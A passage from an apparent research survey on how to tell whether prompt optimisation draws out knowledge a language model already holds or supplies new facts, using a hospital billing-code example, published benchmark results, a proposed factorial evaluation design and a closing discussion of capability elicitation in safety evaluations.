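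Both Gemini models are now old, and more recent experiments with Kalamang have used much smaller models. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave Qwen3-4B dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages with each sentence to translate. Reinforcement learning on other languages raised its chrF score for translation into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6. When they repeated the training and testing with one kind of text left out, the score fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the example sentences and 1.5 without the grammar. Small models therefore still get little from grammatical explanations. These results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with the same book.

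### Six routes for the hospital's codes

The hospital could give the assistant its billing codes in six ways, which differ in what someone has to prepare and in how they fail.

| Route | What goes in | What happens when someone asks a question | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Facts that somebody writes down once | The model reads all of them | Cost and distraction grow with length |
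| Retrieval | A searchable collection of documents | A search adds a few matching passages to the prompt | The search misses the right passage |
| Agent's notes | Lessons from earlier attempts | The model reads the notes | Poor feedback produces false lessons |
| Skill documents | Procedures, sometimes with scripts | The model opens those that look relevant | The model overlooks them or follows bad advice |
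| Trained cache | Vectors tuned on a collection of documents | The model loads the vectors in place of the text | Any change to the documents requires new training |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples | The model answers from its changed weights | Other abilities can suffer, and facts are hard to update |

### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Aycock and colleagues also compared retrieval with fine-tuning on Kalamang, using the same example sentences for both. For retrieval, a program searched for sentences that shared long strings of characters with each word of the sentence to translate. About 800 words of text retrieved this way led to better scores than the whole book for translation into Kalamang, and came within a point of the book's score for translation into English.

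Fine-tuning NLLB, a small translation model, on the example sentences took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English, in each case almost five points below Gemini with retrieved sentences in its prompt. The two models differ in many ways, so fine-tuning may not be the cause of the gap. But Gemini itself scored even lower when fine-tuned, 6 to 12 points below Gemini with the same sentences in its prompt or NLLB trained on them.

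A weaker model got more from fine-tuning. When translating into Kalamang, Llama 3.1 8B scored 15.0 with retrieved sentences, 18.5 after fine-tuning and 24.6 with both, so the hospital does not have to choose between the two.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using the text in its prompt. Šnajdr and colleagues compared reinforcement learning that rewarded good translations with ordinary fine-tuning on correct ones. Fine-tuning scored higher on the varieties of Romansh (a Swiss language) in the training data, 60 to 52. On five unrelated languages outside the training data, Qwen3-4B averaged 18 before training, 27 after reinforcement learning and 9 after fine-tuning, although its prompt included dictionary entries and examples each time. If the same happened at the hospital, an assistant fine-tuned on this year's codes could become worse at reading next year's from a table.

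### Do people write better documents than models do?

When an expert's document helps a model but one the model writes for itself doesn't, the expert probably supplied something new. If both help equally, the model probably had the knowledge already. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *SkillsBench* for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The agent sees a short description of each skill and decides whether to open it.

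The benchmark has 87 tasks, such as finding places at risk of flooding or comparing hedge funds' official filings, and a program checks the results. Human-written skills, which could not include the solution to a particular task, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. For three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills before solving the task using only those.

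| Model and agent software | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Human-written skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The self-written skills hardly got a fair test, so people may not have supplied as much missing knowledge as the results suggest. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened its skills. Skills that an agent never reads cannot lower its score by 11 points, so something else about the procedure must have caused much of the drop. Missing runs explain about three points at most. On one task, Claude spent the whole session writing a skill and never produced a solution.

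According to *SoK* (2026), self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the loss varies between versions. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the models write these skills after seeing the task and use them immediately, so the benchmark does not test whether they can write reusable ones.

The gains from human-written skills do not prove that the models lacked the knowledge either. On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard method, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The method is widely published, so the models had very likely learned about it and needed only a reminder. The skill for hedge-fund filings, which raised the pass rate from 0% to 68.5%, described a government data service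 and its file formats, and some of those details may well have been new to the models.

Models can also write much better skills if they have a chance to improve them. *Skill∞* (2026) presents an optimiser that revises skills automatically. On SkillsBench, its skills reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that the model wrote without optimisation. (The benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so these figures are comparable with one another but not with those in the table.)

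Experts' documents therefore help far more than a model's first draft, but not necessarily more than a draft the model has improved through trial and error. A first draft can contain only what the model draws from its weights and the task. Trying a skill out adds information about what works, as does an expert's past experience, so who wrote the document matters less than whether the writer had information from outside the weights.

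### Notes from an agent's own attempts

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such outside information helps. In its method, ACE, the model attempts a task and writes short notes on the lessons from the result. An ordinary program adds the notes to a list, counts how often each one has helped or done harm, and removes near-duplicates. DeepSeek-V3.1 both attempted the tasks and wrote all the notes, so no stronger model could contribute facts.

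They ran ACE with and without access to the correct answers for its training tasks. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as email. The other two tasks are the financial ones Zhu and colleagues used to test SAGE.

| Task | No optimisation (%) | GEPA with correct answers (%) | ACE with correct answers (%) | ACE without correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
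| Financial formulas | 67.5 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Financial categories (FiNER) | 70.7 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 71.1 |

Correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, where the apps return results and error messages that show the agent what it got wrong. On FiNER, which has 139 categories, ACE gained 7.6 points with correct answers and only 0.4 without them. DeepSeek-V3.1 evidently could not work out the finer distinctions by reviewing its own attempts. When it took notes during the test itself, without correct answers, its score fell to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading signals can corrupt the notes.

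On the formula task, ACE gained 15.5 points without being given the correct answers. The improvement had to come from the model's weights, the questions or any feedback from running the formulas, so most of it probably came from drawing out what the model already knew. SAGE's similar gain on the same task, also with DeepSeek-V3.1, may therefore have had little to do with new facts.

A model can also lose knowledge by rewriting its notes. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, has the model rewrite all its notes after each task. In one run on AppWorld, the model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes. ACE avoids this by changing notes one at a time. The best length for the notes seems to vary widely. The method in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which also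 optimises how the model takes notes, produced contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

### Starting from an expert's causal graph

An expert can also write the first draft and leave an optimiser to correct it. Zhao, Wang and Yang (2025), in *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?*, did this with a causal graph, a set of statements about which factors affect which. One statement in a graph for predicting the severity of road crashes is that the driver's blood alcohol level greatly increases the chance of a fatal crash.

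In the EGO-Prompt method, the task model first writes a short guide to the parts of the graph that apply to the case, then makes its prediction. GPT-4o compares predictions with the correct answers and proposes changes to the instructions or the graph, which may add, delete or edit statements. The program keeps a change only if it raises the score on 100 validation cases. On data about COVID-19 hospital admissions, for example, the optimiser added a link from the state of the healthcare system to admissions.

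Zhao and colleagues tested EGO-Prompt on crash severity, trends in hospital admissions and travellers' choice of transport. They report a relative improvement of 7.32% to 12.61% over the best rival method. With GPT-4o mini, EGO-Prompt's average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases) was 0.410, compared with 0.382 for the best rival. Readers can use the paper's other experiments to separate the expert's contribution from the optimiser's.

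| Version, with GPT-4o mini | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.328 |
| Optimised prompt, no graph | 0.345 |
| Expert's graph, no optimisation | 0.362 |
| Expert's graph left unchanged, optimised prompt | 0.334 |
| Graph and prompt both optimised | 0.410 |

The expert's graph alone seems to help more than optimisation alone, and the two together help most. But optimising the prompt around an unchanged graph removed most of the graph's benefit, which suggests that the scores are very noisy. Each test had about 100 cases, and Zhao and colleagues reported the best of three runs, so a difference of two or three hundredths means little.

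The graph may also have worked mainly by drawing out what the model already knew. GPT-4o mini had surely learned that drunk driving makes crashes deadlier, and the statement may only have directed it to the relevant line of the crash report. The labelled cases could have added something new, such as how much each factor matters in these data.

### A book as a trained cache

As a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again for each word it writes. The cache can be very large. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) give the example of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that needs 84 GB of memory to answer one question about 128,000 tokens of text.

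They replaced the full cache with a much smaller one, which they call a cartridge, and tuned its vectors in advance for a particular collection of documents. The model reads a short passage, makes up questions about it and answers them. An algorithm then adjusts the cartridge until the model, using the cartridge instead of the passage, makes nearly the same predictions as it did with the passage. The model's weights stay fixed, so a cartridge is a kind of soft prompt. The made-up questions and answers matter because, with a cartridge tuned only to reproduce the text, the model could recite it almost perfectly but was poor at answering other questions about it.

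On average, cartridges matched the results of keeping the text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. They also let Llama 8B, which accepts only 128,000 tokens, use the whole Kalamang grammar, which takes up 484,000 in its original typesetting format. A cartridge for the whole book scored up to 11.0 chrF points higher than a prompt containing only the first part. It did about as well as a prompt containing a 60,000-token version from which people had removed the irrelevant material.

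Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried storing the material in LoRA's added matrices. As they made these matrices larger, accuracy on the general exam questions of MMLU fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%.

Training a cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight high-end GPUs. That is reasonable for a drug reference that hundreds of staff consult every day. It is less practical for billing codes if a committee adds new ones every week, though the hospital could list recent codes in the prompt and retrain the cartridge occasionally.

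### When the text is there and the answer is still wrong

Supplying the right information does not guarantee a right answer. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were very unlikely to have, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new product. The experts also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this knowledge. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

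GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and newer models may do better. Still, the results show how large the gap between having information and using it can be. The inputs averaged only about 10,000 tokens, so extreme length was not the main difficulty. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements for answers on CL-bench to the task or its context. Even so, twelve methods for making better use of the context improved only a little on putting all of it in the prompt.

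Some of the contexts contradict what models learned in pretraining, for instance by changing historical events or scientific definitions. Dou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to models ignoring the context. That category can include oversights as well as cases where a model relied on its pretraining instead, so it doesn't show how many failures came from conflict. The hospital would face such a conflict if its rules on painkillers were stricter than national guidance. Testers could check for this beforehand with an invented rule.

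The opposite danger is that a model trusts text that is wrong. One SkillsBench task asks for the mass of a scanned object. A self-written skill stated confidently that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Two runs used the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The data must have been somewhat ambiguous, because the benchmark's checker now accepts the millimetre reading too.)

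Even human-written skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues found that some skills led agents away from a simpler method that would have worked, or towards software they could not debug.

Long documents also tend to help less. Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, compared with 0.7 for the longest, although only five tasks had skills that long and those tasks may differ in other ways. The effect was clearer in the Kalamang researchers' tests on Guarani, a language that Gemini 1.5 Flash could already translate to some extent. Putting a whole Guarani grammar in the prompt lowered the model's score for translating into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while a few retrieved examples raised it to 29.2.

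Retrieval keeps the prompt short but can select the wrong text. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) compared agents that had to load the right SkillsBench skills with agents that chose for themselves, in some cases with distracting skills from a collection of 34,000 mixed in. Performance dropped substantially as the choice became harder, even though the right skills were always available.

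Longer prompts are also slower and more expensive to process. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the maximum throughput of Llama 8B on one GPU fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Providers can avoid much of this work by keeping the KV cache for text that stays the same between questions. In Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-5.1, this reuse covered 91.8% of input tokens and cut input costs by 82.6%. Retrieved passages change with every question, so they benefit much less.

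### When a fixed prompt is enough

The hospital's table of 500 codes takes up about 5,000 tokens. With a saving like the one Zhang and colleagues measured, the table would cost about as much per question as 870 tokens of new text. A fixed table is therefore affordable, and the choice between it and retrieval depends mainly on accuracy. Suppose the assistant finds the right code 90% of the time in the full table and 98% of the time among five retrieved lines that include it. Retrieval is then more accurate only if the search finds the right line more than about 92% of the time (0.90/0.98).

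The balance shifts as the number of facts grows, since arbitrary facts take up space roughly in proportion to their number. A stock list with 50,000 entries of ten tokens each would take 500,000 tokens, and almost none of the entries would matter to any one question.

A prompt optimiser has a further difficulty with rare facts, because it learns mostly from the questions in its examples. If staff ask about all 500 codes equally often, 200 past questions will on average cover only

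1 − (499/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

of the codes. Covering 95% would take about 1,500 questions. A rule that applies to one question in ten, by contrast, will come up about 20 times in the same 200 questions, and it may take only a sentence to state.

The referral to the duty pharmacist, the staff's abbreviations and the letter T for telephone codes are rules of this kind, so an optimiser could find them and a fixed prompt could hold them. The codes should come from the hospital's records, through a complete table or a search. Somebody has to keep those records up to date, because a prompt that an optimiser wrote in March will not contain a code that the committee approved in April.

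## What an evaluation that separates the two would have to measure

The hospital can now give its assistant an optimised prompt, a table of codes or both, and it wants to know what each contributes. An ordinary test won't show this, because its questions mix facts the assistant has stored with facts it hasn't. The hospital would first need to sort the questions by whether the assistant has stored the facts needed to answer them. It would then test the assistant with the prompt alone, the table alone and both together, and trace where the information in the optimised prompt came from.

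### Facts the model holds and facts it cannot hold

Half of the questions should be about facts the model has encoded. The tester can find these as Calderon and colleagues did, by having the model continue the original source text. A fact's presence in a well-known source doesn't show that the model has encoded it. Wikipedia supports every answer in FACTS Parametric, a recall test described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), so models' training data probably included those facts, but the models may not have retained them.

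Models also differ a great deal. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked five models roughly 1,800 questions on events from before their training cutoffs, the dates their training data end. Without documents, GPT-5.1 answered 78% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 only 41%. The tester therefore has to sort the facts again for each model.

The other half should be about absent facts, which the model cannot have learned because they are private, too recent or invented. Private facts, such as random billing codes, are the safest choice for the hospital. But outsiders can't check the test without seeing the questions, and publishing them would let future models learn the answers.

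Recent facts are easy to collect. *FutureBench* includes 1,802 questions about events after the models' cutoffs, and without documents the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of them correctly. In professional subjects, though, a recent date is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the answer. On *ORQA* (2026), a test of occupational knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources published after their cutoffs as on older ones, probably because the newer questions drew on professional knowledge that had not changed.

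*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet its predictions matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of the findings that showed an effect. A research question often reveals much of its answer, because people seldom study whether a drug has an effect that nobody expects.

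Recent questions are also scarce, and they soon predate the cutoffs of newer models. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), only 56 of the test puzzles dated from after 1 May 2026, and three of the nine models had cutoffs later than that. A lower score on those puzzles could also mean that they were harder. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after an earlier date is no substitute for recent questions. Li and colleagues cite previous research finding that models still use the later knowledge.

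Invented facts avoid these problems but can make a test harder in another way. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure of the text and the questions. Each prompt included the document, so the models had everything they needed, but all nine did worse at reasoning about the invented versions when the answers depended on the replaced details, by up to 15.7 points on one type of question. They rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so confusion with memorised facts explains little of the drop. *SynthWorlds* (2025) also found that models did worse in invented worlds than in familiar ones, even when they could read the relevant pages.

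A tester should therefore not treat the difference between scores on real and invented facts as a measure of missing knowledge. It is safer to compare scores within each group before and after changing the prompt or adding documents. Matching the two groups in structure, as Tighidet and colleagues did, also helps, but their annotation took about 200 hours.

### Why failed questions are a bad choice

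Counting a fact as absent whenever the model gets it wrong can make a new prompt look better than it is. Suppose the hospital has 400 four-option questions about codes that the assistant cannot know. The assistant guesses 100 of them correctly, and the tester removes these as "known". On the remaining 300, the ordinary prompt has a score of zero by construction. Any new prompt that leads to a fresh set of guesses will then get about 75 right, an apparent gain of 25 percentage points, even though the assistant still knows none of the codes.

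*LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data affect a model's answers, reports results for unseen questions that were kept only if a model failed them, and for questions selected only by date. Selecting by date avoids the bias of filtering by failure but includes some questions that a model can answer from older knowledge. The hospital can avoid both problems by defining absent facts by their origin and testing encoded facts on fresh attempts that were not used to select them.

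The evaluation also has to measure the score from guessing, which may not be 25% on a four-option test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used biology benchmark. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The hospital could run the same check by showing a model the options without the question.

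### Testing the prompt and the documents separately

Each group of questions then goes through four versions of the test: the ordinary prompt and the optimised prompt, each with and without documents that contain the answer. This is a factorial design, meaning one that tries every combination of the factors. Let A stand for accuracy. The two main quantities are

elicitation gain = A(encoded, optimised prompt, no documents) − A(encoded, ordinary prompt, no documents)

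provision gain = A(absent, ordinary prompt, documents) − A(absent, ordinary prompt, no documents).

The evaluation would measure the elicitation gain on facts the model has already encoded, because the model then has the knowledge it needs to answer. It would measure the provision gain on facts the model lacks, because a document about an encoded fact may only help the model recall it.

It is also useful to compare the original and optimised prompts both without documents and with them. If the optimised prompt raises accuracy on facts missing from the model when no documents are provided, either information was added to the prompt or the model is guessing more often or better. If it raises accuracy when the documents are provided, it helps the model use them.

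*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* measures an example of the last case on the CL-bench tasks, keeping the full context in the prompt throughout. The model first lists the rules that the context sets for an answer, such as required labels and formats, then writes the answer and checks it against the list. GPT-5.1 solved 28.14% of the tasks this way, up from 22.55%. It did worse with a list from a different task than with no list. So a prompt can still draw more out of a model when all the information is already there.

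A prompt can also make a model use documents less well, which only a test that supplies documents can show. Lai and Huang compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to check the passage's reliability and then answer from it or decline. When asked about recent events and given a correct passage, all six models were less accurate with the second prompt. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 63.4%.

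The same prompt had an even larger effect on false passages. When a passage about an event before o4-mini's cutoff contained a planted wrong answer, the model adopted that answer 33.9% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 87.0% with the checking prompt. The hospital should therefore include some false or irrelevant documents in its test, because if every document is correct, the scores won't penalise prompts that make the model trust documents blindly.

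The tester should fix the documents in advance so that a poor search doesn't distort the comparison. Lai and Huang gave every prompt the same passages, matched in length, and used a program to check that only the true passage contained the right answer. A second experiment can then replace the fixed passages with the hospital's search system.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital has 300 facts about drugs, which the model has encoded, and 300 facts about its own codes, which the model lacks. Each fact has one four-option question.

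| Questions | Ordinary prompt (%) | Optimised prompt (%) | Ordinary prompt and documents (%) | Optimised prompt and documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 on encoded facts | 60 | 72 | 93 | 94 |
| 300 on absent facts | 25 | 26 | 88 | 91 |
| All 600 | 42.5 | 49 | 90.5 | 92.5 |

The elicitation gain is 12 points and the provision gain is 63. The optimiser did almost nothing for half of the questions, but the pooled scores without documents don't show this. Someone who saw only their rise from 42.5% to 49% might expect another round of optimisation to bring a similar improvement.

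The pooled rise also depends on the mix of questions. With nine encoded facts for every absent one, the same prompt would raise the score by 10.9 points, from 56.5% to 67.4%. With the proportions reversed, the rise would be 2.1 points. Two teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same optimiser if one tested it on drug interactions and the other on billing codes.

The next step is to check whether the 12 points could be luck. Both prompts faced the same questions, so the tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose outcome changed. Suppose there were 54 recoveries (from wrong to right) and 18 regressions (from right to wrong). If the prompts were equally good, the two would be about equally common. The test statistic is

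z = (54 − 18) / √(54 + 18) = 36 / 8.49 ≈ 4.2.

A value this far from zero would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the elicitation gain is about 7 to 17 points.

Suppose there were 30 recoveries and 27 regressions among the absent facts. Then z is 3/√57, or about 0.4, which is consistent with chance. The interval runs from about −4 to 6 points, so the test cannot rule out a small gain.

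The tester has to compare the two gains directly, because one significant result and one non-significant result do not prove that the gains differ. Here the difference is 11 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 18, so the prompt does seem to help more with encoded facts. With 50 questions of each kind instead of 300, the interval would be about two and a half times as wide and would include zero.

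Guessing makes both gains look smaller than they are. The usual correction for guessing among four options raises the elicitation gain to 16 points and the provision gain to 84.

### Splitting by fact and repeating the search

The questions used for optimisation must cover different facts from those in the final test. Splitting the questions at random does not achieve this. Suppose each fact has four questions, including a reworded one and a reversed one, and a coin flip assigns each question to training or testing. For any test question, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. The optimiser would have seen most of the tested facts, with their answers.

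The evaluation should therefore keep all questions about one fact in the same split, along with questions about facts that can be inferred from each other, such as the interactions of drugs in one class. People who write prompts by hand should not see the held-out questions either. In their comparison of published experiments, Mitra and Mahmud point out that a person refining the rules for a system called Trace2Policy had also read errors from the held-out questions in the first round.

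Several questions about one fact also provide less evidence than the same number about different facts. If the 300 encoded questions covered 100 facts, with three questions each, and the changes in outcome for questions about the same fact had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would double and z would fall from 4.2 to 3.0. Tighidet and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole documents rather than single questions when they calculated their confidence intervals.

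McNemar's test also compares only two particular prompts, so it can't show how well the optimiser would do on a second run. Mitra and Mahmud repeated the later rounds of one search on legal questions ten times, with two kinds of feedback. Test accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points with one kind and 5.7 with the other, compared with 2.0 points in the original run. To judge an optimiser rather than just one of its prompts, a tester should run several complete searches and report all the results.

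### Controls on the optimiser

If accuracy on facts the model lacks rises without documents, the tester needs to find out where the information came from. They can do this by varying the optimiser model, its access to corrected examples and its access to a search tool. Testing every combination takes eight versions of the optimiser, but four are enough to answer most of the question.

| Optimiser model | Corrected examples | Search tool | Likely source of a gain on absent facts |
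|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | No | No | Guessing, or facts that were not really absent |
| Task model | Yes | No | A rule or pattern in the examples |
| Stronger model | No | No | The stronger model's own knowledge |
| Task model | No | Yes | Documents that the search found |

The first version should show no gain beyond guessing. If it shows a larger gain, the tester should check the questions. In the third version, the tester can also put the test questions directly to the stronger model. It will do no better than the assistant on a random billing code, but it may well answer correctly about a recent drug approval that a smaller, older model did not learn.

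Researchers have compared optimiser models, though not for this purpose. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-5 as writers of mathematics prompts for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5's prompts gave better results in 9 of 12 comparisons, but with the optimiser PromptBreeder, switching to GPT-5 lowered the score from 46.6% to 36.3%. A stronger writer may give instructions that a weaker model cannot follow well, which would hide any benefit from the writer's extra knowledge.

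*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) kept Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the task model and had either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.5 write the prompts. Scores on six benchmarks differed by only 1.66 points on average, and scores on a set of legal tasks were identical. But both prompt-writing models are large and recent and probably know many of the same facts, so the comparison does not show what would happen if the task model wrote its own prompts. Neither study separated facts the task model had encoded from facts it lacked.

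### Checking what the final prompt contains

Optimisers tend to put answers into prompts unless something prevents it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes an optimiser that improves the guidelines by which another model writes prompts. Without a restriction, it drifted towards guidelines that led that model to include the reference answer. The researchers added a limit on how much a prompt could overlap with the answer. The limit caught long copied passages but missed prompts that contained only the conclusion, so they also compiled a list of phrases that typically introduce an answer.

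Leaks can occur at several stages. *AgentGrad* (2026) used a language model to look for correct answers in the optimiser's intermediate text. It found them in 11.5% of the comments on single examples and in none of the 312 summaries made from those comments. Yet 3 of the 48 final prompts contained material specific to one example. The optimiser model had also received worked examples directly, so such material could reach the prompts without passing through the summaries.

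A person at the hospital should therefore read the final prompt and list every factual statement in it. They should record where each one probably came from, whether it is true and whether it is relevant to any test question. A program can find exact matches, but it takes a person to recognise a paraphrase such as "short phone reviews take the code after the one for home visits".

The tester then runs the prompt again without its factual statements. In the invented example, suppose accuracy on encoded facts falls only from 72% to 70%. Most of the elicitation gain then came from the instructions. If accuracy falls to 62%, most of the gain came from the facts. Since none of them answers a test question directly, they may have helped the assistant recall related facts, as a list of Nepalese kings helped a model recall the tenth.

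Removing lines also shortens the prompt, which can change the results. The tester could replace the lines with true but irrelevant facts of the same length. But irrelevant facts can also do harm, as they did in the reversed GEPA search, so it is best to test both the shortened prompt and the one with replacements. A third run, with the facts but without the optimiser's instructions, would show whether each part works alone or only in combination.

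### What existing benchmarks cover

| Work | Facts of known status | With and without documents | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Encoded, for each model | Source passages used only to test encoding | No |
| Lai and Huang | Recent events, plus older ones sorted by a single answer | Yes | No, eight fixed prompts |
| Dou and colleagues | Invented, modified or obscure material | Yes | No |
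| Tighidet and colleagues | Invented versions of famous facts | Documents always supplied | No |
| Li and colleagues on biomedical studies | Recent findings | Yes, with data and tools | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Search results added as a separate method | Yes |

*FutureBench* comes closest to the full design. Its main gap is that it sorts older facts by whether the model answers a plain question correctly once, so its "unknown" group mixes facts the model never stored with facts it stored but failed to recall. An optimised prompt might help the model recall the second kind. Adding the passage test to *FutureBench* and replacing its fixed prompts with an optimiser would supply most of what is missing.

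*LUMOS* roughly approximates this comparison between encoded and absent knowledge, using worked examples instead of an optimiser. Adding five examples to the prompt raised OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on two sets of material from its training data, from 75.5% to 79.0% and from 70.1% to 76.0%. On two sets of later, unseen questions, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 26.3% and from 47.5% to 52.4%. The gains on unseen material were a little smaller, but the model answered nearly half of the last set correctly before any examples were added, which is far too many for that set to count as absent knowledge.

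A less obvious weakness of CL-bench, the benchmark by Dou and colleagues, is that models may already know some of the material in its contexts. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) classified 277 of the benchmark's 500 contexts as public documents and only 184 as fictional. The near-zero score without the contexts doesn't establish that the knowledge was absent, because each task has about 17 requirements on average and an answer must meet all of them to pass. A model that already knew half of the relevant facts would still fail almost every task. A version with separate questions about single facts would show whether the knowledge was absent.

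*BioStudyBench* measures the effect of access to data and research tools more directly. Its 25 tasks come from studies published between July and September 2026, and agents try each one with and without that access. Access raised the pass rate by 47 points on average. The models still passed 24% to 51% of the tasks from prior knowledge alone, even though the selection process had removed findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict. The 47-point gain also includes what the agents worked out from raw data, so it reflects more than the effect of supplying missing facts.

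None of these works tests optimised and unoptimised prompts, each with and without supplied documents, on facts already sorted by whether the model knows them. None varies the optimiser's sources of information either. Among the optimisation studies, the KPPO experiments come closest, but Xu and colleagues did not sort the facts first.

### When a low score is meant to reassure

The same distinction matters in safety evaluations, where testers want to know whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. A model may score low because the prompt was poor or because it lacked a document that a real user could easily supply, so a low score can be falsely reassuring.

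Even a long run of failures is evidence only about the prompt, tools and documents that the testers used, but developers often have to make a broader judgement. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying in 2025 that it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make certain weapons. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, according to its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). To rule out such help, a company needs an estimate of what the model can do under favourable conditions, not a typical score.

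METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published guidelines on how hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities. They distinguish spurious failures, which do not reflect a real limit on the model, from real bottlenecks. For a spurious failure, testers may count the run as a success, patch the problem, or fix its cause and rerun the task. For real bottlenecks, they should make a good-faith effort to improve the model's performance on a set of development tasks, but leave any remaining failures in the final test uncorrected. Like splitting by fact, this stops testers from tuning the model to the test itself. METR's example protocol from the same year suggests that the guidelines could be useful for any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

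The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a checklist, which covers baselines, pilot studies, data leakage and prompt design. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. In 2026, AISI added that the limit on compute during a test also matters. Raising it changed the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving.

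Both organisations therefore put considerable weight on effort, but their categories do not separate elicitation from provision. Because the institute counts internet access as elicitation, a higher score in its tests could come from new information, better use of what the model already knew, or both. METR's two categories do not settle how to treat a missing document. It would make sense to call the failure spurious if the document is public, since any user could add it, and real if it is secret.

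The result would be easier to interpret if evaluators supplied a fixed set of relevant documents in some runs and withheld them in others. They could report all four combinations from the factorial design and base their safety judgement on the highest score. They would also learn which protection matters. Access to the documents deserves attention if the model does well only with them, but if a better prompt is enough, the knowledge is already in the weights.

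Research on filtered training data shows why the test without documents can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with hazardous material filtered out. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the hazardous subject, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions to ask with or without a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well when the passage was in the prompt.

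As the theory would predict, filtering had removed facts but not the skill of answering from a passage. A low score without documents would have accurately measured what was in the weights, but not what the models could do with a textbook. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several.

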